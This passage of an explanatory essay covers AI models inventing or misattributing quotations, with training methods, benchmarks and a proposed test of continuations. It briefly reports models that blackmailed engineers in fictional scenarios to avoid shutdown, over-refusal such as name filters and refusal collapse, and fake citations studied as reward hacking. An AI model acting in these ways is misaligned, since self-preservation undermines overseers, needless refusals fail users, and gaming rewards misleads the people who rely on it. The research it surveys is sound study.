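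The exemption for reviewed text requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance, not just correct the spelling. That standard is sensible, but it would not reliably catch invented quotations, which got past the editors of *The Future of Truth*. Where the duty applies, the publisher only has to disclose that AI generated the text, so readers still would not learn whether the senator had said the words.

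Machine-readable marks help even less with quotations, because at best they show that a model composed a long passage. Ordinary text has nowhere to store hidden data about its origin, so the Commission's voluntary code of practice relies on watermarks, which are statistical patterns in the choice of words. The code exempts text under 200 tokens (about 150 words), and most quotations are shorter than that. Watermarking software creates the pattern by favouring certain tokens wherever several would fit. When a model recites a memorised speech, only one token fits at almost every step, which leaves little room for a pattern.

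### Looking up the source

Looking up the source protects more people than the other responses do, because anyone who receives the quotation with its citation can check it. It also helps defend real quotations against claims that they are fake. The law professor Nathaniel Persily, quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), worries less about people being fooled by fakes than about bad actors dismissing real material as fake. A link to the recording, for example, makes it harder for a senator to disown an embarrassing remark.

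To look up a quotation properly, a model has to find evidence that connects the words to the person, such as a recording, a manuscript, an official transcript or a report by someone who was there. A page that contains the words isn't enough, since plenty of pages repeat misquotations. The model also has to open the page to make sure that it exists.

The model may still miscopy the quotation, as in the Ars Technica case. Ordinary software can catch this by rejecting any quotation whose exact words aren't on the page. The model should then give the speaker, the date and the place where the words appear, and name the translator or version if there are several.

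Sometimes the search finds nothing. How much that matters depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the words were real. Call this chance *s*. If the search never turns up false confirmation, the probability that the words are authentic falls from *p* to

$$p'=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose the model starts with *p* = 0.8. A senator's open letters are normally on the senator's website, so *s* might be 0.9, and an empty search lowers the probability to about 0.29. For a remark at a county fair, *s* might be only 0.3, and an empty search lowers the probability to about 0.74. Both results are below the 0.9 threshold, so the model should not present the words as authentic in either case. It would be right to doubt the letter, but the remark is still probably authentic, so the model should not declare it a fake.

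When the model finds no source, it should say where it looked and leave out the wording it would have supplied, since a user who sees a good sentence is likely to use it. It can offer the person's closest known statement, with a source, or ask where the user came across the words. If new text would serve the user just as well, it can offer a labelled draft. Searching for a private person's words can itself be intrusive, so a model should not search the web for a neighbour's old posts to complete a letter in the neighbour's name.

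### A decision procedure

A model can take these considerations in order, starting with the question that is easiest to answer and using judgement only where a source or a simple question can't settle the matter.

1. Is the user writing in their own name, or plausibly for the person named? If so, help with the draft, don't invent facts, and point out any new promise or change of position.
2. Does the user want words that already exist? If the request doesn't make this clear, look for an existing text or ask.
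3. If the user wants existing words, look up the source, quote it exactly and cite it. Without a search tool, compare *p* with the threshold for that kind of statement, then present the words, hedge or leave them out. If no reliable text exists, explain that.
4. If the user wants new words, consider what could happen if the text lost its label, and whether the subject is one on which the person should be asked first. Decline the few dangerous or intrusive requests and offer an alternative. Write the rest with a label that says the words are invented.

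If asked for the Gettysburg Address, the model should recite it. For a speech this famous, *p* is so high that looking it up first adds little, and most users need only the words. The model should name a particular copy, such as the Bliss copy, only if it has checked the text against that copy. Naming one is a more specific claim than "Lincoln said this", and a recital from memory could easily mix two copies. Otherwise, if the user seems to need precision, the model should mention that the copies differ slightly.

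When asked for Lincoln's Lost Speech, the model should explain that no transcript survives, give the *Alton Weekly Courier*'s summary and offer Whitney's version under Whitney's name. It should compose a new version only if the user wants one, and label it. Whitney's text may be the only record of some of Lincoln's real phrases, as his defenders could argue against historians who dismiss it. But even if each sentence had an even chance of being Lincoln's, that would be far too low to justify presenting them as his words, and a user who gets the text under Whitney's name loses nothing.

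When asked to complete a letter attributed to a senator, the model should first look for a published letter with the same opening. If it finds none, it should say so and ask whether the user wants a new one. If the subject is an ordinary political one, such as a bridge toll, the model can then write the letter with a note at the top, the word "imagined" in the signature, and no letterhead or date. It should decline to write a confession, a withdrawal from an election or a letter to the senator's child.

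This is the least secure of the four verdicts. A critic can point out that the senator never agreed, that readers can't recognise imitations, that labels have modest effects, and that a forger can remove them in a minute. The critic would conclude that the model has written most of a forgery and should have refused. A defender can reply that a forged letter about a bridge toll does limited harm and is easy to write without a chatbot, while a refusal would turn away every teacher, satirist and press aide. That reply weakens as the stakes rise. Close to an election, reported speech would be better even for a letter about a toll, unless the user clearly needs the senator's voice.

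When a tenant asks for help with a letter to their landlord, the model should finish the letter and leave a blank for any fact it needs that the tenant hasn't given, such as the date the boiler failed. The letter needs no label, because the tenant will adopt the words by sending them. The landlord needs to know what the tenant is reporting and asking for, not who chose the phrasing, which answers the objection that the landlord will assume the tenant wrote every word. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) raises a similar objection about politicians, noting that they have long used speechwriters but arguing that undisclosed AI text may not reflect what its supposed author means. The more serious worry is that the tenant will sign the letter without reading it, but the blanks help because the tenant has to go through the letter to fill them in.

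## Training a model to mark what it invents

A developer who wants a chatbot to admit that it made up the end of a senator's speech has to train it, or at least instruct it, to do so. Researchers have tried several methods, most of which taught models to admit ignorance about facts or maths problems, where software can check each answer. Only some of the work on quotation has dealt with attributed text, so it is partly guesswork how well the other methods would work for it.

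### Fine-tuning on known and unknown answers

Ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to guess. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, point out that every question in the usual training data comes with a confident answer, even if the model knows nothing about the subject. Their alternative has three steps:

1. The model answers every question in a training set once.
2. Software compares these answers with the correct ones and sorts the questions into known and unknown.
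3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" after the known ones and "I am unsure" after the unknown ones.

The objective is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, which is to predict the next token of each example. Only the examples differ.

Zhang and colleagues scored models on whether they were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. In one set of factual questions, on subjects that were not in the training data, a model with 13 billion parameters scored 77.3 out of 100 with the method and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. But a model with 7 billion parameters scored lower with the method (74.6) than with ordinary fine-tuning (78.1). On familiar subjects in that set, the method raised scores by less than half a point. In a set of multiple-choice questions on familiar subjects, it raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score by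 about 17 points but smaller models' scores by less than one point.

A blunter version of the method replaces the answer to each unknown question with "I don't know". This can make a model decline questions it could have answered. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that accuracy on one set of trivia questions fell from 45 to 29 per cent for this reason. They found two causes. Some questions that the model represents in almost the same way had opposite labels, as might happen with two speeches by one senator if the model had memorised only one of them. The model's knowledge also shifts during fine-tuning, so some examples teach it to say "I don't know" to questions it has become able to answer. Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out many of the conflicting examples.

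Researchers disagree about what models learn from such examples. Zhang and colleagues concluded that admitting ignorance is a general skill that carries over to new tasks. *KARL* (2026) argues that models mostly memorise patterns of refusal, so they refuse harmless questions and do poorly on unfamiliar subjects. The mixed results on unfamiliar subjects suggest that the skill doesn't carry over reliably. With attributed text, a memorised pattern would probably be a rote disclaimer, such as a warning after every quotation from a politician, even one from a well-documented speech like the Gettysburg Address.

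All these experiments used factual questions. To adapt the method, a developer could collect the openings of well-documented speeches, have the model continue each one several times, and compare the results with the archive. If the continuations matched, the training example would show the model simply reciting the speech. If they didn't, it would show the model saying that it doesn't remember the wording. The developer would also need examples in which the user asks for new text and the model writes it and labels it as invented. Otherwise the model might learn to say it doesn't remember whenever a request names a senator, even when a comedy writer is asking for a new sketch.

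The archive would need careful preparation. A model that recites the Nicolay copy of the Gettysburg Address shouldn't be marked wrong for leaving out "under God", which that copy lacks. Even a perfect match with Whitney's reconstruction of the Lost Speech doesn't show that Lincoln said it. Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting questions without an answer key, by asking each one ten times and measuring how much the answers varied. That method would count the Voltaire misquotation as known, because a model would repeat it consistently.

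### Penalising confident errors

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, which are scored by software or another model, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns about guessing therefore depends on how guesses are scored.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students in an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so even a student with a one per cent chance of being right should guess. Nine of the ten popular evaluations reviewed in the paper graded models this way. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a model that answers "I don't know" is at a disadvantage even if it is more trustworthy.

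Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points, so a model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

$$p-9(1-p)=10p-9$$

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.9, the threshold for presenting a quotation when a false one does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. A model that is 80 per cent sure of a senator's words would lose one point on average by giving them, whereas under right-or-wrong grading it would gain an average of 0.8.

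The question has to state the penalty for a wrong answer, because how cautious a model should be depends on that penalty. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of late 2025, with 4,326 factual questions. The models declined to answer more often when the stated penalty was higher. But with a penalty of 9, all four had average scores below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

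They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and withholds its answer if the two versions disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score because it withheld some correct answers, including lucky guesses. When the question included the scoring rule for errors, the safeguard raised every score. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a change that makes the model invent less. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, since a model that fails to find the senator's letter still gains by guessing what it contained.

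This was a test of finished models on facts, and quotations would be harder to score. One wrong word in a recited speech is a smaller error than an invented paragraph, so the scorer would need a rule for near matches. A new sketch has no correct wording, so a scorer that compared it with an archive would penalise every line. Developers could avoid discouraging creative writing by applying the penalty only when the user wants existing words. Kalai and colleagues likewise exempt fiction from their objection to confident falsehoods.

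### Results of training with penalties

Even a small penalty for errors can preserve a model's willingness to say "I don't know". The right-or-wrong reward in *TruthRL* (2025) gave −1 to both false answers and admissions of ignorance, so training did not favour the honest response, and admissions of ignorance soon fell to nearly zero. They survived when the reward was 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a false answer. Reasoning models may especially need this correction. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a finding from an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, that fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24 per cent worse at declining unanswerable questions.

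A penalty of 1 corresponds to a fixed threshold of 0.5, which might suit a pub quiz but is too low for text in which a real person confesses to bribery. Training one model to follow whatever threshold the user sets is harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier attempt that used the *t*/(1 − *t*) penalty and produced a model that behaved the same at every threshold. The paper traces the failure to a common training algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

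Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and the other half are "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, the wrong answers score 0.5 below the average, and the standard deviation is also 0.5. With a penalty of 9, both figures are 4.5. After the division, a wrong answer counts as −1 in both cases, so the model gets the same signal whether the user wanted 50 or 90 per cent confidence.

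He and colleagues left out the division. They also scaled down the rewards at high thresholds as training went on, so that a few huge penalties would not outweigh all the other rewards. Scaling all the rewards for a question by the same factor doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 30,000 maths and general knowledge questions. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. When told to answer everything, it was almost as accurate as a model trained without penalties.

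The results were much weaker on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of questions about such facts, the model knew fewer than 5 per cent of the answers. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell short of the requested level by 38 percentage points on average, and a larger model did little better. A senator's remark at a county fair is more like these facts than like a maths problem, so a model trained this way might invent the remark even when told to be careful.

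Rewarding caution can also make a model give up altogether. In one experiment in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small network could solve a maze for a reward of 1 or walk to a safe square nearby for 0.4. With two standard algorithms, it quickly learned to walk to the safe square every time. When the reward for the safe square was 0.1, it hardly ever went there. Once a model almost always does the same thing, it has too few other outcomes to learn from, so training can hardly change it. A chatbot in this state would decline to recite even a text it knows well, such as the Gettysburg Address.

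Arora and colleagues avoided the collapse with a different objective:

$$(1-c)\log P(\text{success})+c\,\log\bigl(1-P(\text{error})\bigr)$$

Here *c*, between 0 and 1, sets how much caution matters. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the objective heavily penalises any policy that never succeeds. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and reduced correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The researchers tested the method on maths, mazes and the game Minesweeper, but not on quotations.

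A fall in invented answers means little unless researchers also report how often the model answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares a model that answers 5 per cent of questions, nearly always correctly, with one that answers 80 per cent and is right 90 per cent of the time when it does. The first gives false answers to 0.05 per cent of all questions and the second to 8 per cent, but the second is far more useful.

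Training can also improve hedging. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a confidence *q* with each answer. A correct answer scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one scores −*q*², so the model does best on average when *q* matches its chance of being right. If that chance is 70 per cent, the model scores 0.49 on average by giving 70 per cent and only 0.40 by claiming certainty. Damani and colleagues report that this training improved both accuracy and calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. But when He and colleagues trained a model this way, it output confidence only in steps of ten percentage points. That is too coarse for quotations, where a hedge may be needed at 95 per cent confidence but not at 99.

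### Teaching written principles and the reasons for them

Scoring works best when there is a correct answer to compare with. But a model has to apply a principle to decide whether a letter written in a senator's name needs a label. Developers can train models to do this with documents like Claude's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes how its researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, to follow a constitution. They first fine-tuned it on synthetic documents, written by a Claude model, that described the constitution's rules in various settings. They then collected questions to which a rule applied and had gpt-oss-20b answer them with the constitution in its instructions. They removed answers and reasoning that broke the rules and trained the model on the rest without the constitution, so that it would learn to behave as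 if the text were still there. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with another Claude model judging each answer against the constitution. They mixed in maths and coding problems along the way.

A developer could use the same method to train a model not to present words as a person's own without a source or a warning. The judge would be the weak point, because it can easily check whether an answer has a label but not whether a quotation is authentic, unless it can search an archive. A fluent invention with a plausible citation might pass. The model could also learn to label everything in order to score well, which would bring back the rote disclaimer. To prevent this, the judge would have to penalize a false label on a genuine speech as severely as a missing label on an invented one.

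The constitution could also explain the rule. Anthropic wants Claude to understand the relevant considerations well enough to write the rules itself and to act sensibly where they fail. A rule to label invented quotations doesn't cover Whitney's Lost Speech, because the model would be recalling the text rather than inventing it. The reason for the rule is that readers shouldn't come away with a false belief about what someone said, and a model that had learned this could work out that Whitney's name belongs on the text.

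It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour in training whether it has learned the reason for a rule or just the wording. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) warns that a model can give the right outputs for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It also says that training can lag behind changes to the Spec or accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, and that training can never cover every case. A model that had learned to label the speeches it invents for politicians might therefore leave an invented letter from a novelist unlabelled.

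Researchers have mostly tested training on principles against more dangerous behaviour than misquotation. The recipe partly follows the approach in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which responded to experiments where models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons to a model on synthetic text about a constitution. The add-ons made models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, although the training text contained no jailbreaks. Strengthening the add-ons improved resistance further but made the models less willing to help with harmless requests. A similar add-on for attributed text might also catch more forgeries but refuse more harmless requests from teachers.

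### Training and prompting models to quote

Some researchers have tried to get models to reproduce real text more often. In 2023, Weller and colleagues added phrases such as "According to Wikipedia" to their questions and measured how much of each answer appeared word for word in Wikipedia. The phrases increased the overlap without any training. In 2024, researchers at Johns Hopkins University introduced Quote-Tuning, which trains a model to quote by default. They generated several answers to each question, used software to identify which ones contained more text from Wikipedia, and trained the model to prefer those. This increased verbatim quotation by up to 130 per cent without lowering the quality of the answers.

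Both methods deal with copying a trusted source rather than crediting the right speaker. If Wikipedia quoted the Voltaire line in an article about misquotations, a model could copy the line exactly and still wrongly credit Voltaire. The reward for copying is also unsuitable for a sketch or a mock debate, which calls for new words. A developer would have to switch it off for such requests or risk the model copying encyclopedia text into a satirical speech.

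Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *QUILL*, gave models passages with a gap and asked for a suitable quotation from a well-known person or work. Of GPT-4o's quotations, 79 per cent were genuine, while Llama 2 13B invented more than half of its own. The models did much worse at matching an author or source named in the passage. GPT-4o scored 0.23 out of 1 on this measure, so even its genuine quotations often came from the wrong author or source. Showing the models one or two examples first made no significant difference.

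QUILL's remedy does not retrain the model. Xiao and colleagues built a database of 32,022 quotations in English and Chinese, each with an author or source. The software then works in four steps:

1. It finds the quotations closest in meaning to the passage.
2. It ranks them by how predictable the quotation and the text after it are in that context, and by how rarely the quotation appears online.
3. It puts the top quotation and its author or source into the prompt.
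4. The model works the quotation into the passage.

The system scored a perfect 1.00 both for authenticity and for matching the named source, but its quotations came from the researchers' own database, and the authenticity check looked there first. The English ones came from BrainyQuote, AZQuotes and Goodreads, popular sites where a misattributed line can easily appear. Human checkers approved 99 of a sample of 100 English quotations, but they used search engines, which also find many pages crediting Voltaire with Hall's sentence.

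The ranking favours rare quotations to avoid clichés, but these are harder for a reader to check. It put the best quotation first 49 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4o. Because the model still rewrites the passage in the last step, it could alter the quotation.

*QUILL* is about finding a quotation for the user's text. The same design could also help continue a speech the user has started, if it had an archive of full speeches instead of short quotations. It would help with the Gettysburg Address and with a senator's published letters, but it would have nothing to retrieve for a letter the senator never wrote.

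Some newer systems copy quotations directly from the source instead of having the model retype them. With the citations feature that Anthropic introduced for developers in 2025, the model points to a passage in a document it has been given, and software copies the words from there. This would have prevented the kind of error Ars Technica published, provided the tool had opened the right blog post. The model can still choose a bad passage, such as a line the speaker was reading from an opponent's letter.

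Another approach is to trace a model's output to its training data. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the full training data of the institute's own models and within seconds highlights long passages that match the output word for word. If a supposed quotation from a senator matches nothing in the training data or in a retrieved document, the model has probably invented at least part of the wording, and the chatbot can say so. A match is weaker evidence that the quotation is real, since the training data contains forgeries and misquotations. The tool needs access to the training data, which most developers keep secret.

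### Why a system prompt is weaker, and why base models lack both safeguards

A system prompt is the easiest way to make a model label its inventions. A developer can add an instruction and remove it the same day if it causes trouble, whereas training takes longer and is harder to undo. But the instruction works only where someone includes it. Anthropic's rule on public figures, for example, doesn't apply to the API, whereas trained behaviour would apply there too.

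A prompt also competes with the rest of the conversation. After fifty messages of work on a speech, the instruction at the top is a small part of what the model is processing. Lowet and Kurzeja found that their trained add-ons beat prompts particularly in long contexts and against attacks spread over several messages. They measured resistance to misuse, not labelling, but a forger who keeps pressing a model over a long conversation is making much the same kind of attack.

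A prompt also can't give a model an ability it lacks, so an instruction to warn users about invented quotations is of little use if the model can't tell which ones it invented. Training can link the model's internal signs of uncertainty to what it writes, although the results on obscure facts show that this link can be incomplete.

An openly released base model has neither safeguard, since it has had no assistant training and no company adds a system prompt when someone runs it on their own computer. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would still make up facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even if its training data contained no errors and plenty of admissions of ignorance. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Many remarks by local politicians probably appear only once as well.

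Someone who downloads a base model could put a rule at the top of the prompt, but the model would treat the rule as the beginning of a document and might continue with more rules. An opening that resembles a scholarly edition, where a source usually follows each quotation, would probably work better, though the model could invent the source too. Lowet and Kurzeja trained some of their add-ons on base models, so if somebody made one for attributed text, a careful user could install it, but a forger would leave it out.

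## Testing what models do

No published benchmark seems to give a model the opening of a text attributed to a real person and grade the continuation. Researchers have tested related skills, such as naming the author of a quotation, quoting a news article correctly and admitting ignorance. Their results give some idea of how often models would fail, and parts of their designs could be used in a more direct test.

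### Naming the author of a quotation

In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on AttriBench, a collection of quotations with known authors. The models had to name the author of each quotation, whereas the usual request gives a model the name and asks for the text.

The researchers started with about 500,000 quotations, kept those of 5 to 30 words, allowed no more than ten per author, and built two datasets from the result. One has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The other has 7,656 quotations by 3,324 Asian, Black, Latino and White authors, also in equal numbers. Models recognise famous authors more easily, so a gap between groups might only have reflected fame. The researchers therefore matched authors across groups by the number of Google results for their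 names.

When asked directly who wrote each quotation, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were right about 25 to 27 per cent of the time on the first dataset and 21 to 23 per cent on the second. Six of the 11 models were right less than 10 per cent of the time. These figures probably understate what a current chatbot can do, because the researchers switched reasoning off, or set it to the minimum for the one model that required it, and newer models have since come out. The figures also don't separate wrong names from answers of "I don't know", although only wrong names mislead people.

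GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet recognised White men's quotations about 10 percentage points more often than any other group's. For nine of the 11 models, accuracy on White authors was at least twice as high as on Latino or Asian authors. The cause is unclear. Berman and colleagues checked whether the web prints White authors' names beside their words more often by searching Google for the exact words of 3,188 quotations together with the author's name, and found little difference between the groups. Black women had the highest average by a small margin, yet the models recognised their quotations least. A developer who tests a chatbot only on Lincoln and Kennedy will therefore overestimate how well it recognises quotations in general.

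Berman and colleagues also asked the models to summarise the context in which each quotation was written, using a prompt that didn't name the author. They call leaving the author out of the summary "suppression". GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47 per cent of White men's quotations and 64 per cent of Black women's. Some of these omissions occurred because the model lacked the information to identify the author, so the researchers repeated the test with the author's name in the prompt. GPT-5.1 then failed to give the right name only about 4 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, still failed for 15 per cent of White men's quotations and 26 per cent of Black women's.

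The models had to answer in one sentence, which may have led them to leave out the name. Berman and colleagues don't claim that omitting it is always wrong, but a reader can't easily check a quotation without a name. Suppression also shows that a model may be able to identify the author of a line but not name them unless asked.

AttriBench is less informative about popular misquotations because the researchers deleted any quotation that their source listed under more than one author. This avoided disputes about the right answer, but it probably removed many of the quotations that models are most likely to misattribute.

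### Quotations in news answers

In February 2025 the BBC published a test in which ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity were given access to its website and asked 100 questions about the news. Of the quotations they took from BBC articles, 13 per cent were altered or did not appear in the article cited. These errors occurred even though the assistants, much like the tool behind Ars Technica's false quotations, could have read the originals.

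The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a larger second round, apparently the latest. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the same four assistants in 14 languages. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems, and 20 per cent had major errors of accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers.

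The broadcasters treat the accuracy of direct quotations as a separate category and distinguish fabricated quotations from altered ones. Software can find both by searching the source for the exact words, but a person has to read an altered quotation to decide whether it still means the same thing. The overall figures also cover answers that contain no quotations, so they don't measure how often an assistant misquotes people.

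Both rounds are now more than a year old. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. That would help, because companies replace the models behind these assistants several times a year. The journalists also asked ordinary news questions, so an assistant could avoid misquoting anyone by not quoting, which it can't do when a user types the opening of a speech and asks for the rest.

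### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) measures how often models guess. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark asks factual questions on many subjects. The company defines its hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a fall in the guessing rate from 92 to 51 per cent. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50 per cent for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's next models guessed more often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent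 for GPT-6.2 Sol.

A rate of 50 per cent doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong, since it leaves out the questions the model got right. The benchmark's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining costs nothing. From the published scores, accuracy and rates, one can work out roughly what happens to every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
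|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Which model does best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If wrong answers carry no penalty, Claude Opus 5.5 comes first. If a wrong answer cancels out one right answer, Gemini 4 Carbon comes first. If it cancels out nine, as in the earlier example of a false quotation, Argon scores about 29, Carbon 16 and Opus 5.5 about −91.

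These questions have short factual answers, so they don't show what a model does with a passage it has partly memorized. Asking for references tests this more closely. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found that more than four in ten responses named a real paper. In the references that the researchers could verify, the journal and year were usually correct, but the models often gave the right first author and made up the others. A model can make the same kind of mistake with a speech it has partly memorized.

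### Refusing requests about real people

Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate can't detect over-refusal, because a model that declined every question would score zero, the best possible score. Argon declined about half of the questions, and the published figures don't show how many of those it could have answered.

Evidence on refusals involving real people is thin and mostly anecdotal. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A few other names caused the same error, including those of the law professor Jonathan Turley and the Australian mayor Brian Hood, who had both complained about false statements ChatGPT made about them. A filter like this blocks true statements as well as false ones, and it also affects everyone else with the same name.

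Benchmarks for over-refusal mostly test whether models refuse harmless prompts that contain alarming words. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of the harmless prompts, though models have changed a great deal since then. XSTest doesn't measure how often a model refuses to write a sketch about a senator or to finish a tenant's letter, and nobody seems to have published a rate for either.

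### A test of continuation

A direct test would need four kinds of opening: authentic ones with a known continuation, such as the opening of the Gettysburg Address; authentic ones with no continuation, such as an unfinished letter; false ones, which the named person never said or wrote; and popular misquotations, such as the Voltaire line. Results for disputed texts, such as Whitney's Lost Speech, would need to be reported separately because graders could not agree on which kind they are.

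Each set would be split in half, with the names of living people in one half and dead people in the other, making eight sets. The testers would use every opening in three requests. In the plain request, the user asks how the text continues. In the fictional request, the user asks for a new ending for a sketch or a story. In the ghostwriting request, the user claims to be drafting for the named person or, if that person is dead, for an estate or a museum. This gives 24 combinations, or cells.

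The right response depends on both the opening and the request:

| Opening | Plain request | Fictional request | Ghostwriting request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic, continuation known | Give the recorded words, or admit not remembering them | Write a new ending and label it | Draft a new ending without inventing facts |
| Authentic, no continuation | Explain that none is known | Write a new ending and label it | Draft an ending without inventing facts |
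| False | Say that no such text is known | Write the piece and label it | Help, but mention that the opening matches no known text |
| Popular misquotation | Give the usual wording and say who really wrote it | Write new lines and label them | Help, but warn that the line is misattributed |

Dead people's ghostwriting cells also need a label, since nobody named in the text can adopt the words.

The authentic openings should range from famous to obscure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) has a useful design that compares well-known references, obscure but real ones, and requests that no real reference could satisfy. If models made up references only because they couldn't recall the real ones, they should do so about equally often for the obscure references and the impossible requests. A difference would suggest another cause, such as training that rewards answers for looking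 well supported. The study also compares versions of the same model at successive stages of post-training. The same comparison with speeches could show whether training a model as an assistant makes it more or less likely to invent text.

Parliamentary records could supply thousands of obscure speeches. Speeches given after a model's training ended would also be useful, because the model can't have memorised them. If it continues one of these without a search tool, almost anything it adds is invented, so the tester doesn't have to guess what was in its training data.

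False openings are harder to produce responsibly. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) had GPT-5.1 write plausible falsehoods, some credited to experts who don't exist, and then checked by hand and on Google Scholar that each was made up. Testers shouldn't do this with living people's names, since they would be publishing fabricated quotations that later models might learn. They could instead give the model a stock greeting such as "Dear friends," and ask it to complete a letter that the person's office has confirmed it never sent. Or they could credit an obscure authentic passage to the wrong person. If the model recites the real continuation, it should also correct the name.

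### Four measures

**Verbatim accuracy** applies to plain requests with a known continuation. The tester compares a fixed stretch, such as the next 50 words, with each authentic version and keeps the best match:

$$A=\max_v\left(1-\frac{d(y,v)}{\max(n_y,n_v)}\right)$$

Here *y* is the model's text, *v* is an authentic version, *n* is the length of each in words, and *d* is the fewest single-word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Because the score uses the best match, a model doesn't lose marks for following one authentic copy of the Gettysburg Address instead of another, though it could lose a few for blending two.

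The formula gives every word equal weight, so a model that leaves "not" out of a 20-word sentence scores 0.95 even though it reverses the meaning. Graders should also record whether the errors materially change what the speaker said, which is what American courts ask about altered quotations.

**Unmarked invention** is the share of all responses in a cell that present invented words as the person's own, with no label or hedge. The total includes responses without a continuation, so the measure shows how often a user would be misled. The tester should report it alongside the share of requests the model declined.

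To measure **needless refusal**, the tester can send each fictional or ghostwriting request twice, once with a senator's name and once with "a senator" in its place. If a model writes the unnamed version and declines the named one, the name caused the refusal. The test also needs a smaller group of requests that a model should decline, such as a fake withdrawal from an election, because otherwise a model that never refuses anything would look ideal. Developers won't all agree on which requests belong in each group. A model that follows the rule on public figures in Claude's system prompt would decline many of the fictional requests, and the test would count those refusals as needless even though Anthropic asked for them. Testers should report the scores in a way that shows such policy disagreements.

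**Label survival** measures how often later readers of a copied excerpt could still tell that the words are invented. Software can cut each labelled text into the pieces that people tend to copy, such as a paragraph or a single sentence, and check each piece for a label. For example, a five-paragraph letter might have a note attached to the first paragraph and the word "imagined" in the signature after the last. If someone copies one paragraph at random, a label survives two times in five. If they copy two adjacent paragraphs, it survives half the time. People choose the most striking line rather than a random one, so the testers should also ask volunteers which sentence they would share and check that one.

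### How many items each cell needs

With 400 items in a cell, the result has a margin of error of about five percentage points. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent items, the usual 95 per cent margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

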